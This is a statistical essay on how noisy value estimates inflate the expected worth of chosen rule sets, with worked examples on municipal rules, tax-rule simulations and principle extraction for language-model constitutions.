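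Each duty's score is (*p* − *s*) for civility plus half of (*p* − *s*) for timeliness, because the weight of 2 cancels the halving in the promotion function. The noise in one judgement has a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. Halving a judgement divides its variance by four, so a score has a variance of 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. The difference between the two scores has twice that variance, 0.20, and a standard deviation of about 0.45.

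The true difference is 0.3, or 0.67 of those standard deviations. The noise reverses the order when it favors the worse option by more than 0.67 standard deviations, which happens about 25% of the time. Each wrong choice loses 0.3, so the average regret is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Berman and colleagues derive the same formula for a test with two versions, multiplying the true difference by the chance of picking the worse one.

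The average disappointment is the standard deviation of the difference, 0.447, multiplied by the height of the standard normal curve at 0.67, 0.319, which gives about 0.14. The winning duty has an average estimate of 0.37 and an average true value of 0.22. Since the better duty is worth 0.3, the global winner's curse is about 0.07, and the rest of the 0.14 is regret.

The city usually chooses correctly, but its estimate for the chosen duty is still too high on average. The estimate is about 0.10 too high when the narrow duty wins and about 0.28 too high when the wide duty wins, an error nearly as large as the better duty's whole advantage. The city can't tell which case it is in, because either way it sees a winner with a respectable positive score.

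If the city can enact neither duty, as the integer programme allows, the average disappointment rises slightly, to about 0.17, and the average regret to about 0.09. The city now rejects both duties whenever both scores are negative. Previously it had to enact one of them, which usually turned out better than its score, and these cases lowered the average disappointment.

All these figures depend on the assumed noise. A survey as large as the Czech one in the previous section, with a standard error of at most 0.024 per judgement, would almost never rank the two duties in the wrong order.

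### Errors that options share

So far the errors have been independent, but a panel unusually fond of tidiness will probably overrate both duties. Smith and Winkler explain the effect with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overrated or underrated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option is overrated, in which case the chooser picks an overrated one. If the two errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one option is always overrated, and the chooser always picks it.

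Positive correlation between the scores' errors therefore reduces disappointment, and negative correlation increases it. The next table shows this for the two litter duties, keeping the noise in each score at 0.32 and changing only the correlation.

| Correlation between the errors | Wrong duty chosen | Average disappointment | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 29% | 0.188 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 25% | 0.142 | 0.075 |
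| 0.5 | 17% | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Negative correlation can come from the way people answer. In the Dutch energy consultation, participants had a fixed number of points to divide among the options, so anything that inflated the average for one option had to lower the average for the others. Having participants rate each option separately on a fixed scale avoids this, and a panel that is generally generous or strict then affects all the options alike.

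Perfectly shared errors make the choice reliable, but not the estimate. In the last row of the table, the city always picks the narrow duty, yet the number it reports for that duty is still typically off by 0.32. The overestimates and underestimates cancel only over many decisions, which helps little when a single council has to budget for one rule.

Bias shared among judges has a different effect from bias shared among options. If all the judges overrate the same rule, that rule gains an advantage over the others, and adding more judges of the same kind barely helps. Arbuzov calculates that averaging twelve judges whose individual biases have a correlation of 0.9 removes bias about as well as averaging 1.1 independent ones. The average looks steadier because its random error is only 0.29 of a single judge's, but it remains almost as biased as one judge's estimate. To reduce disappointment,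 a policy maker should therefore have the same people judge every rule and choose people who don't all think alike.

### Why the highest estimate can still be the best choice

Gelman (2026) argues in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* that picking the highest score can be sensible even though it leads to an overestimate. He considers a decision tree in which somebody chooses between two options in each of several situations, then averages the results to estimate the value of the whole tree. That value comes out too high because the average uses the higher of the two estimates in each situation.

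A method can keep disappointment small by choosing badly. If a city chose between the litter duties by tossing a coin, its choice would not depend on the estimates, so the estimate for the chosen duty would be right on average. But the city would choose the wrong duty half the time, and its average regret would double from 0.075 to 0.15. If it chose the duty with the *lower* estimate, the result would beat the estimate by 0.14 on average, but average regret would rise to about 0.22.

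Based on their simulations, Berman and colleagues recommended choosing the version with the highest raw average to keep regret low whenever the versions differed. Lowering the winner's estimate afterwards makes the forecast more realistic without changing the decision. The city in the litter example should still enact the duty with the higher score, but tell the council to expect a result below that score.

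This advice holds only if the estimates are about equally noisy. If one rule scores 0.35 based on two people's judgments and another scores 0.30 in a survey of two thousand, much more of the first score may be luck, and the second rule could well be the better choice. Arbuzov gives an extreme example in which ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them. A bidder who knows the exact value wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in five hundred auctions. A well-understood rule would be chosen just as rarely over nine equally good but poorly studied rules. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior one and gives noisy estimates less weight, can therefore change which rule is chosen as well as how well it is expected to do.

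In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A published method for choosing and evaluating assignments still estimated gains of around 60%, in line with the 22–75% estimated in studies of real refugees. Because the true gain was zero, the chosen assignment was as good as the best available, but it fell short of its forecast by the entire estimated gain.

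Noise explains only part of the disappointment. The models behind such forecasts tend to pull their predictions towards zero where they have little data. That error may be small for the assignments officials made in the past but large for the unusual ones an optimiser tends to select. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science* over the past decade, and all but two used such a model to evaluate their proposals.

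Matching refugees to cities can still help. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the teams that had published the estimates, one of them recalculated the gains without relying on a model's predictions and found that real gains remained.

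## How errors change which rules are chosen

The litter example had a single winner, but a solver usually enacts a set of rules, many of which may have been chosen partly because their values were overestimated. These errors add up across the set. Errors also lead the solver to include some harmful rules and omit some useful ones. Simple assumptions about noise are enough to calculate how large these effects should be, but researchers do not appear to have measured them on real rule sets. The closest evidence comes from choices between projects, software features and conference papers.

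### From one rule to a hundred

Take a rule with no conflicts, no redundancy and no cost. The solver enacts it whenever its estimated score is above zero. Let μ be the rule's true score and σ the standard deviation of the noise in its estimate, and suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution. The solver leaves the rule out whenever the error falls below −μ, so those low errors never enter the total and can't cancel the high ones. Averaging the errors that do enter gives

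average disappointment from one rule = σ × φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve, 0.40 at zero and 0.24 at one standard deviation from it.

Kessler proved a closely related result in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* for companies that test new features on a random share of their users and launch those whose estimated benefit exceeds a threshold. On average, a launched feature's estimate is too high by σ × φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*)), where *z* is how far the threshold lies above the true benefit, in standard deviations, and 1 − Φ(*z*) is the chance that the estimate exceeds the threshold. Multiplying this average by that chance and setting the threshold to zero gives the formula for a rule.

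The formula gives the same result for a good rule and an equally bad one. For example, a rule worth σ and a rule worth −σ each add 0.24σ to the average disappointment. The solver enacts the first 84% of the time, and the estimate of its value is then 0.29σ too high on average. It enacts the second only 16% of the time, but the estimate is then 1.53σ too high on average.

For a whole set, the contributions add up:

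average disappointment = Σᵢ σᵢ × φ(μᵢ/σᵢ).

If a city has a hundred candidate rules that are all worth zero, the solver selects about fifty of them and reports a total value of about 40σ. At the noise level assumed for the litter duties, 0.32 per score, that total is nearly 13. The city can't be pleasantly surprised, as it might well have been with a single choice between two duties, because the solver selects only the rules with positive errors. If the errors are independent, the total overestimate is between about 28σ and 52σ in 95% of cases.

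Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, simulated almost this situation. Of a hundred yes-or-no choices, 14 were worth 1 and 86 were worth −1. Each estimate was the average of three noisy measurements and had a standard deviation of 0.82. Saying yes to every choice with a positive estimate gave an average estimated total of 18.36 and an average true total of 2.97. The formula predicts this gap of 15.39 exactly. It also shows the errors in the selection, which on average included about 12.5 of the 14 good options and 9.5 of the 86 bad ones.

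A perfect selection would have been worth 14, so the average regret was about 11. For a single free rule, the average regret is |μ| times the chance that noise puts the estimate on the wrong side of zero. It is zero for a worthless rule, since choosing it or not makes no difference, and close to zero for a very good or very bad one. It peaks at about 0.17σ when the true score is three quarters of a standard deviation from zero. The rules that inflate the promise most are therefore not the ones with the highest average regret.

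### Permitting or forbidding the same action

Under the linear promotion function with no discount for permissions, the score for forbidding an action is the negative of the score for permitting it. An error that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount, so any nonzero error leaves one of the two rules overrated.

If permitting has a true score of μ and noise of σ, the solver permits the action when the estimate is positive and forbids it when the estimate is negative. Each rule contributes σ × φ(μ/σ), and together they give

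average disappointment = 2σ × φ(μ/σ).

When the two rules are equally good, and so both worth zero, this comes to 0.80σ. It would be 0.56σ for two equally good options with independent errors. With a discount *d* on permissions, the 2 becomes 1 + *d*, and μ and σ are those of the undiscounted score. Obliging and forbidding an action are exact opposites whatever the discount.

The Czech decision on adoption by same-sex couples has this form, with scores of 0.07 for permitting it and −0.07 for prohibiting it. Suppose that 0.07 is the true score and that the noise is also 0.07. This assumed noise level is about three times the most that sampling could produce, to allow for other things that vary between surveys. A repeat of the survey would then reverse the recommendation 16% of the time. The winning rule would score 0.082 on average, but its true score would average 0.048, so the average disappointment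 would be 0.034. Each reversal would lose 0.14 in true score, so the average regret would be about 0.022. With the same noise, the decision on divorce, which has a score of 0.25, would be reversed in fewer than one in 5,000 surveys.

Czech opinion could also be evenly balanced, with a true score of zero. Even then, the winning rule would score 0.056 on average, and 0.07 or more in about a third of surveys. If the noise is that large, Serramia and colleagues' result is weak evidence that Czechs favour either rule.

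For each action, the integer programme allows a country to enact neither the permission nor the prohibition. But the two rules are mirror images, so one of them has a positive score whenever the estimate isn't exactly zero, and the solver will never leave both out. A list that offers both rules for each of a hundred actions therefore produces a hundred rules, even if nobody cares about any of the actions. At full weight for permissions, the total score is then about 80σ too high.

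### Which rules the errors favour

The noise in a rule's score depends on its weights and its type as well as on the survey. Suppose each judgement has independent noise τ. Under the linear function, an obligation or prohibition has

σ = (τ / √2) × √(sum of the squared weights of the values it affects),

and a permission has *d* times as much. With τ at 0.2 and weights of 2 and 1, this gives the 0.32 of the litter duties. The contribution σ × φ(μ/σ) always grows with σ, whatever the true score, so the rules with the noisiest scores account for most of the disappointment.

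Noise helps only rules whose true score is below the bar, and it hurts those above it. Suppose the bar is zero. If a rule's true score is −0.1, raising its noise from 0.05 to 0.3 raises its chance of enactment from 2% to 37%. If the true score is 0.1, the same change lowers the chance from 98% to 63%. When a city has room for only a few rules, the bar is high and most candidates' true scores are below it, so poorly studied rules have an advantage. For example, if a city picks ten rules from a hundred worthless ones, and half of the hundred have twice the noise of the others, the noisier half will take eight or nine of the ten places.

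*Optimal strategies for selecting project portfolios using uncertain value estimates* (Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo, 2014) shows that a selector who models the uncertainty can expect to pick more of the projects that belong in the best portfolio. Without that modelling, projects that rank highly because of noise in their estimates displace better ones.

Weights have a similar effect. Suppose ten worthless duties each affect a different one of ten ranked values. Under the doubling weights, the score of the duty on the top value is 512 times as noisy as that of the duty on the bottom one, and the top duty produces half of the total disappointment. The top three produce 88%. A heavy weight makes each mistake larger, but it doesn't make the solver more likely to get the sign of a score wrong, because it multiplies the true score and the noise equally. If rules compete for places, a duty on the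 top value whose score is inflated by noise will beat a sound duty on a lower value.

Permissions are in the opposite position. A discount of 0.5 halves both the true score and the noise, so a free-standing permission is chosen as often as an obligation based on the same judgements and disappoints half as much. But permissions lose out when places are limited. If half of the hundred worthless rules were permissions at that discount and the others were obligations based on equally noisy judgements, the obligations would take eight or nine of the ten places. The policy maker picked the discount to express a preference between kinds of rule, and probably didn't intend it to determine which rules are chosen because of lucky errors.

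Kessler's figures from Amazon show how unevenly such errors can affect different groups. The company credits product groups with the estimated benefits of the features they launch. Kessler took the features that met the launch criteria in 2023 and adjusted their estimates for noise, which cut the total to 41% of the raw sum. One group's share of the total fell by half, and another's rose by about 40%. Nobody observed the true benefits, so the adjusted figures depend on the assumed spread of true effects. Still, if a city credited each value with the scores of the rules enacted to promote that value, the values with the noisiest estimates would probably get too much credit.

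### Budgets, conflicts and shared errors

Most candidate rules are not free-standing, but an exact optimiser still treats each one predictably. Raising one rule's estimate raises the total of every set that contains the rule and leaves all other sets unchanged, so it can never remove the rule from the best set. Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each rule therefore has a threshold, which depends on the estimates of the other rules, and is chosen when its own estimate exceeds that threshold. For a free-standing rule, the threshold is zero. A rule that conflicts with another must also have a higher estimate than its rival, and under a budget a rule must have a higher estimate than whatever it would displace.

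With independent noise, a rule's contribution to the disappointment is therefore σ × φ((bar − μ)/σ), averaged over the possible bars. This can't exceed 0.40σ, so the average disappointment is at most 0.40 times the sum of all the σs, whatever the conflicts and budgets. The hundred free-standing worthless rules reach this limit because each one's true score equals the bar.

The table gives derived figures for a hundred worthless rules under several arrangements. In each case, the solver may also leave places empty.

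| Arrangement | Average number enacted | Average disappointment | Disappointment per enacted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-standing rules | 50 | 40σ | 0.80σ |
| 50 conflicting pairs with independent errors | 37.5 | 34σ | 0.91σ |
| 50 pairs that permit and forbid the same action | 50 | 40σ | 0.80σ |
| Budget for ten rules | 10 | 17σ | 1.7σ |
| Free-standing rules that all share one error | 50 (all or none) | 40σ | 0.80σ |
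| Budget for ten rules that all share one error | 5 (ten or none) | 4σ | 0.80σ |

A budget lowers the total overestimate here because the solver chooses fewer rules, although those it chooses are the most overestimated of the hundred. If every rule were clearly worth having, a budget would instead raise the total overestimate. Without a budget, the solver would enact all hundred rules, and their errors would cancel on average. If the rules were equally good and the budget allowed only ten, the solver would again choose the most overestimated ones, and their total estimated value would again be about 17σ too high.

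Project selection usually looks like this second case. Kettunen and Salo (2017), in *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection*, simulated 500,000 choices among projects worth 5 on average, where both the true values and the errors had a standard deviation of 1. Picking two projects out of three led to an average disappointment of 0.60, compared with 1.80 for picking two out of ten. A longer list gives the selector better projects to choose from, but also more projects whose value is overestimated.

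One of their worked examples has 40 projects and room for ten. A random ten would be worth 100 on average. The ten with the highest estimates have an estimated value of 125, but their expected true value, given those estimates, is about 113. A manager who ignored the selection effect would also calculate only a 5% chance that the true value is below 115. The actual chance is about 70%, and the value with a 5% chance of doing worse is 105. For a council that has to set money aside in case its rules fail, this mistake is probably more serious than overestimating the expected value.

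Errors that all the rules share cancel only when the number of rules to be chosen is fixed, as when the city had to enact one of the two litter duties. Otherwise, the solver enacts every rule that scores above zero. If a hundred free-standing worthless rules share one error, it enacts either all of them or none. The disappointment still averages 40σ, but it is now zero half the time and averages about 80σ the other half. Arbuzov makes the same distinction for selection panels. A shift that affects every candidate equally doesn't change their ranking, but it does change how many are admitted when the bar is fixed in advance. A panel that scores rules too generously in general will therefore leave a city with too many.

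An error in a weight also affects many rules at once, but it raises some scores and lowers others. If the survey overstates how much people care about civility, every rule that promotes civility scores too high and every rule that demotes it scores too low. The solver then fills the set with overrated civility rules. Collecting more judgements on individual rules wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the weight.

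### How much of the set another panel would change

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had two independent committees review the same submissions. According to Arbuzov, 49.5% of the papers that one committee accepted in 2014 were not accepted by the other, and the figure for 2021 was 50.6%. The two committees' average scores correlated at between 0.55 and 0.59. With the measured correlations and acceptance rates, Arbuzov's model gives 48.1% for 2014 and about 49% for 2021, so this level of disagreement in scores is enough to explain the difference between the accepted lists. This is the only one of the model's 31 applications that Arbuzov checked against measured magnitudes.

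Turnover depends on how selective the choice is. If each NeurIPS committee had accepted half of the submissions, the same correlation would imply that the other committee rejected about 30% of the papers it accepted. A city that enacts about half of its candidate rules might expect similar turnover from a second panel if the panels agree about as well as the NeurIPS committees did, but nobody knows whether they would. Two panels can also agree because they share a bias, so a stable rule set isn't necessarily a good one.

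Small changes in the weights also alter the chosen set. In *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty*, Ihsine and Ihsine (2026) generated 5,000 software proposals with random ratings for business impact, urgency and strategic opportunity, which they weighted at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. They then varied the weights at random. When the largest weight typically moved by about 0.06, the overall ranking barely changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.988), but about 9% of the proposals in the top tenth dropped out of it. When that weight typically moved by about 0.14, about 20% dropped out.

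Proposals close to the cut-off have similar scores, so swapping them probably loses little total value, though the simulation counted only the swaps and didn't measure the loss. A swap can still matter to individuals, such as someone who has to pay a fine under a rule that replaced another with about the same score. A policy maker could at least rerun the solver with slightly different weights to see which rules enter or leave the chosen set.

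### Exact and rougher solvers

When scores are this noisy, there may be little point in searching for the very highest total. Ihsine and Ihsine measured how much score simpler methods lose. They generated problems in which a budget covered 30% of the total effort and some proposals required others, then compared simple methods with an exact solver. The best simple method, which took proposals in order of value per unit of effort, reached 96.6% of the highest possible score with 12 candidates and 89.6% with 100. Ihsine and Ihsine helped to develop the framework they tested, and their company sells software based on it, but the framework's own measure did worse, at 84.9% with 100 candidates.

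These percentages treat the scores as true, so they do not measure how much real value the rougher method loses. With the hundred worthless rules, it loses none. A solver that stops at 90% of the highest total chooses a set estimated at 36σ, an exact solver chooses one estimated at 40σ, and both sets are worth zero. In Kettunen and Salo's example, half of the variation in the estimates is real, so for any ten projects, each extra point of estimated value adds, on average, half a point of true value and half a point of disappointment. An exact solver is worth using there, although only half of the improvement it reports is real.

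The exact solver can also do worse than a rougher one, as the example from Gupta and colleagues shows. Most of the hundred options were harmful, so a small positive estimate usually belonged to a harmful option whose value had been overestimated by chance. Suppose a rougher solver skips every option with an estimate below 0.6. By the same formulas, its selection would have an estimated value of 15.6 on average, or 85% of the exact solver's. But its true value would be 7.5, compared with 3.0 for the exact solver's selection.

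Whether a rough solver does better depends on which options it leaves out. If the solver instead dropped 15% of the chosen options at random, its selection would also have an estimated value of 15.6, but its true value would be only 2.5. The first solver does better because it leaves out the options whose positive estimates are most likely to be luck. We therefore can't infer much about regret from a solver's percentage of the highest score unless we also know which options it missed.

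Better estimates would have helped far more than either kind of solver. Taking twelve measurements per option instead of three would halve the noise, and the exact solver's selection would then be worth 13.3 out of a possible 14. But the selection's estimated total would fall from 18.4 to 14.1. A city that spent more on its survey might see a similar drop and think its new rules were worse than the old ones.

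## Rules tuned in simulations and principles written for language models

A designer can also score rules without asking anyone to judge them, by simulating the society under each candidate set and keeping the set that produces the best result. Montes and Sierra (2022) argue for this approach in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*. They object that Serramia and colleagues give the solver a number for how well each rule supports each value "without further justification". They think only a rule's outcomes can show how well it serves a value.

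### Tuning tax rules in a simulated society

The integer programme decides which rules to enact. Montes and Sierra keep the rules fixed and tune the numbers inside them. Their example is a society of 200 agents who start with random wealth between 0 and 100, and ten of whom try to evade tax in every round. Its four rules set these numbers:

- the tax rate for each of five wealth groups
- the share of the common fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5%
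- the chance of catching an evader, which cannot exceed one half
- the extra fine for a caught evader

For each value, the designer writes a function that grades any state of the society from −1 to 1. The grade for equality is 1 − 2 × the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. Montes and Sierra take fairness to mean that evaders end up poor, so its grade is 2 × the share of evaders in the poorest fifth of society − 1. The alignment of a rule set *N* with a value *v* is the average grade of the final state:

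alignment(*N*, *v*) = E[*f*ᵥ(final state under *N*)]

Here *f*ᵥ is the grading function and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. They estimate this average by running the society 500 times, for ten rounds each, and averaging the final grades.

Montes and Sierra estimate a rule set's value by simulation, so they have no formula to give an exact solver. They use a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random rule sets. It repeatedly draws two sets, keeps the one with the higher estimate as a parent, and blends the numbers of two parents to make new sets. The five best old sets then replace the five worst new ones. The search ends when a set scores above 0.9, after 50 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations.

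| Rules tuned for | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no taxes or fines) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Both combined | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| The lower of the two alignments | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The combined grade is the product of the two grades, and it is negative if either is negative. Under the rules tuned for equality, most evaders end up among the richest citizens. The rules tuned for fairness take a lot from the wealthier groups, where uncaught evaders are concentrated, and give it to the middle groups. This also makes many honest citizens poorer.

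### How much of the alignment is luck

The noisy score here is the average of 500 runs. Grades lie between −1 and 1, which limits how much they can vary around a given average. For the fairness result of 0.93, the standard deviation of a single run is at most √((1 − 0.93) × (1 + 0.93)) = 0.37, so the standard error of the average is at most 0.37 / √500, or 0.016. For the combined result of 0.66, the standard error is at most 0.034.

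A full search scores up to 50,000 candidates. If they were all equally good and had independent errors, the highest estimate would be about 4.2 standard errors too high, or up to 0.07 for fairness and 0.14 for the combination. The actual overestimate is probably much smaller, because most candidates are clearly worse than the best ones and the searches for equality and fairness could stop as soon as a set passed 0.9. But stopping this way also favours lucky estimates, since a set with a true value of 0.88 can end the search if one batch of runs puts it above 0.9. Montes and Sierra add that carrying over the five best sets guarantees that the best alignment never falls from one generation to the next. When scores are noisy, this guarantee can apply only to the recorded estimate, and a lucky estimate would be carried over with its set.

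The published figures may reflect some of this luck. For the three sets not tuned for the combination, the combined alignment is within about 0.01 of the product of the equality and fairness alignments. The set tuned for the combination scores 0.66, while the product is 0.62 (0.71 × 0.88). Montes and Sierra also divide each set's gain over the unregulated society among the four rules, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for splitting a joint payoff. The shares should add up to the whole gain. They do for equality and fairness, but for the combination they add up to 0.83, while the gain is 0.88.

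Both gaps suggest that the true alignment is closer to 0.62 than to 0.66, but there are other possible explanations. The product would also fall short if runs that ended more equal tended to end fairer, and the shares may contain a misprint, since another table gives their sum as 0.88. Another 500 runs of the winning set would probably settle the question.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

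Running each candidate 50,000 times would cut the sampling error to a tenth, but it wouldn't correct the model. In the simulated society, evaders ignore the size of the fine and everyone else pays regardless of the tax rate. The common fund grows by 5% even under the combined rules, which take 79% of the second-poorest group's wealth in every round. Montes and Sierra call the society a toy and say its tax code isn't meant to be realistic. They chose the number of evaders arbitrarily and expect the best rules to depend on who lives in the society.

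The model's simplifications also affect which rules the search chooses, because they make high tax rates look better than they are. Real people might respond to those rates by working less or hiding more of their money, but the model leaves those reactions out, so the search can choose extreme rates with no loss in estimated value. The optimiser's curse therefore applies to errors in the model as well as to noise in the runs, and more computing reduces only the noise.

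The grading functions are a further source of error. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021), an earlier version of the work, describes them as proxies for the values. The fairness grade depends only on where evaders end up, so a set of rules that impoverishes honest citizens can score 0.93.

### Searching for several values at once

A search for one best rule set must first combine the values into a single number. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, instead search for a range of trade-offs, made up of the rule sets that no other set dominates. One rule set dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The paper uses a similar tax society and adds three values held by particular groups, such as the richest fifth's wish to hold as much of the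 total wealth as possible.

They ran four evolutionary algorithms 30 times each, for 500 generations per run. This produced about six million candidates for the two original values, with 100 rule sets per generation, and up to 12.6 million for all five values, with up to 210 rule sets per generation. The best algorithm depended on the problem. MOMBI2 was by far the worst with two values, but with five it tied for the best on one of the two quality measures.

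Riad and colleagues pool the undominated rule sets from all their searches and report the highest scorer for each value, which inflates the reported scores. The best equality score is 0.99999582. If the average wealth is 50, this means two citizens differ by about 0.0002 on average. An average over many simulations could hardly be that high by luck, because nearly every simulation would have to end in almost perfect equality. However, Riad and colleagues sampled repeatedly only after each search had finished, so the search may have kept rule sets based on good results from very few simulations. Using more values also makes lucky selections more likely, because a set that is overrated on just one value can remain undominated.

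Rules that score highest on one value can score very badly on another. The rules that gave the richest fifth 99.9% of the wealth scored −0.60 for equality. The fairness scores are harder to interpret because they go up to 7, although the formula should not give values above 1.

### Extracting principles from people's choices

Developers of language models also choose rule sets, in the form of written principles. Constitutional AI uses a list of principles, called a constitution, to guide a model's training. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) instead infers a list of principles that would explain people's recorded choices. Each record shows a prompt, two responses and which one somebody preferred. Developers often use such data to train a reward model, which learns to score responses, but a list of principles is easier for people to read and edit than a reward model.

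Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for the list of at most *n* principles that best enables a language model to reproduce the original choices. Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads a pair of responses and the human choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as preferring the more polite response.
2. **Cluster.** Software represents each principle's meaning as a list of numbers and sorts similar principles into a fixed number of groups.
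3. **Sample.** It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for one of the responses, or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. **Filter.** The procedure drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top *n*.

The candidates are the principles left after sampling one from each group, and the noisy score is the number of votes each receives. Selection in the last step inflates this score. If there were 100 candidates, all unrelated to people's choices but relevant to every pair, the best would still look about 66% accurate with 65 pairs and about 57% accurate with 324.

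Random sampling can also let poor candidates through. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that some principles fitted only the preference pair they came from, including one that favoured responses engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked for more general principles and picked the principle closest to the centre of each group. A second variant also grouped similar preference pairs before generating any principles.

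### How well the principles predict new choices

The main published scores come from pairs that weren't used to choose the principles, so they don't include this inflation. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, with three datasets and six language-model setups. They added 30 principles one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved accuracy on the training pairs, then measured accuracy on new pairs.

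| Test on new pairs | Choices reproduced with ICAI principles | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues, reversed choices, 65 pairs | 66% | 27% without principles |
| Findeis and colleagues, reversed choices, 324 pairs | 61% | 34% without principles |
| Henneking and Beger, real choices, 500 pairs | 60.65% | 56.6% with unrelated principles |
| Clifford and colleagues, average of 18 combinations | 64.5% | 50% by guessing |

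Findeis and colleagues reversed the human choices to see whether principles could override a model's usual preferences. The principles could, but always taking the opposite of the model's usual answer would have scored 73% and 66%. On the original choices, the model did about as well with the principles as without them. Findeis and colleagues also used three artificial datasets of only 30 pairs each. For these they report agreement with the original data, so the scores may include some luck from selection.

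Perhaps the most sobering result comes from Henneking and Beger, who found that principles such as preferring cats to dogs did only four percentage points worse than the extracted ones on real choices. The better of their two improved versions raised the score from 60.65% to 60.75%, far too small a gain to distinguish from chance with 500 pairs. On an artificial dataset, the score rose from 92% to 94%, or by one pair in 50. The gain from 71.2% to 76.2% on pairs with a clear difference in quality is harder to dismiss. In each case, though, picking the better version by its test score biases the gain slightly upward.

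A list of principles also doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared the choices of a language model that read the whole list with a simple majority vote of the separate principles, and the two matched only 73% of the time. When different models applied the same principle to the same pair, and both considered it relevant, their votes agreed 73% of the time, compared with about 81% within a single model. A principle's score therefore depends partly on which model applies it, so a developer who switches models can't assume the old scores still hold.

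### Adding people's reasons

People can make the same choice for different reasons. One user in a public dataset used made-up words to say they had a flurk in a glooben. Both responses were requests for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. ICAI might infer a preference for detail from this choice, but the annotator had written that the shorter response seemed dismissive. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to turn such written reasons into candidate principles.

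Their method groups the candidates into 622 clusters and summarises the most central candidates in each. It scores each summary by dividing its correct predictions by the number of relevant pairs plus nine. Adding nine lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply, which may have been right by luck. A principle that is right in six out of six cases scores 0.40, while one that is right in 60 out of 100 scores 0.55. The five highest scorers make up half of the constitution. If all 622 summaries were equally good and their scores equally noisy, the top five would be overrated by about 2.7 standard deviations on average. The other five principles come from general statements about how AI should behave, and the method favours groups of statements with very similar meanings.

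Bell and colleagues then showed this new constitution and one made by ICAI to 51 people, whose answers had played no part in the selection. Forty-one personally preferred the new one. On moral grounding, 43 favoured it and 2 favoured ICAI's, with 6 ties. The general statements came from another dataset and were much more concerned with safety and fairness, so this doesn't show that the written reasons made the difference. All 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution.

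Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, and the advantage disappeared. The only significant difference was in fairness, where ICAI's principles did slightly better. People most often gave accuracy as their reason for preferring a constitution, yet the factuality principle came only tenth out of 20 when people rated each principle separately. This is a problem for any method that adds up separate scores, including the value score, because people's opinion of a set may differ from the sum of their opinions of its parts. Bell and colleagues warn against treating their selection scores as public support, since the public never saw the principles that were scored.

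### When the wording changes the answer

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that positively worded principles, such as those asking for the "most reliable" response, were 27% more likely to match human preferences than negatively worded ones, such as those asking for the "least unreliable" response. Principles about a trait, such as being a reliable assistant, were 5% less likely to match than principles about an action, such as giving a reliable response. If the model will use the same wording later, the effect of wording is a real part of the principle's performance. But it makes the score a poor measure of how much people care about reliability.

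People's ratings can also depend on wording. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words. Context may matter too, since one person in another dataset rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

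These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same problem affects the principles behind Constitutional AI, although their experiments covered only ratings of prompts and responses.

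If they are right, testing a principle on new people would remove the error that comes from who was sampled, but not the error from how the principle was worded. Suppose a council tests ten equally popular principles, each in one wording, and the choice of wording typically shifts support by five points out of 100. The winner will then look about eight points too popular on average, and asking ten times as many people the same questions won't change that.

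## When stronger optimisation lowers the true value

A principle may still be the best of the ten even if its estimated popularity is eight points too high, but searching harder for a high score can also lead to options with lower true value. This is one meaning of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policy makers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

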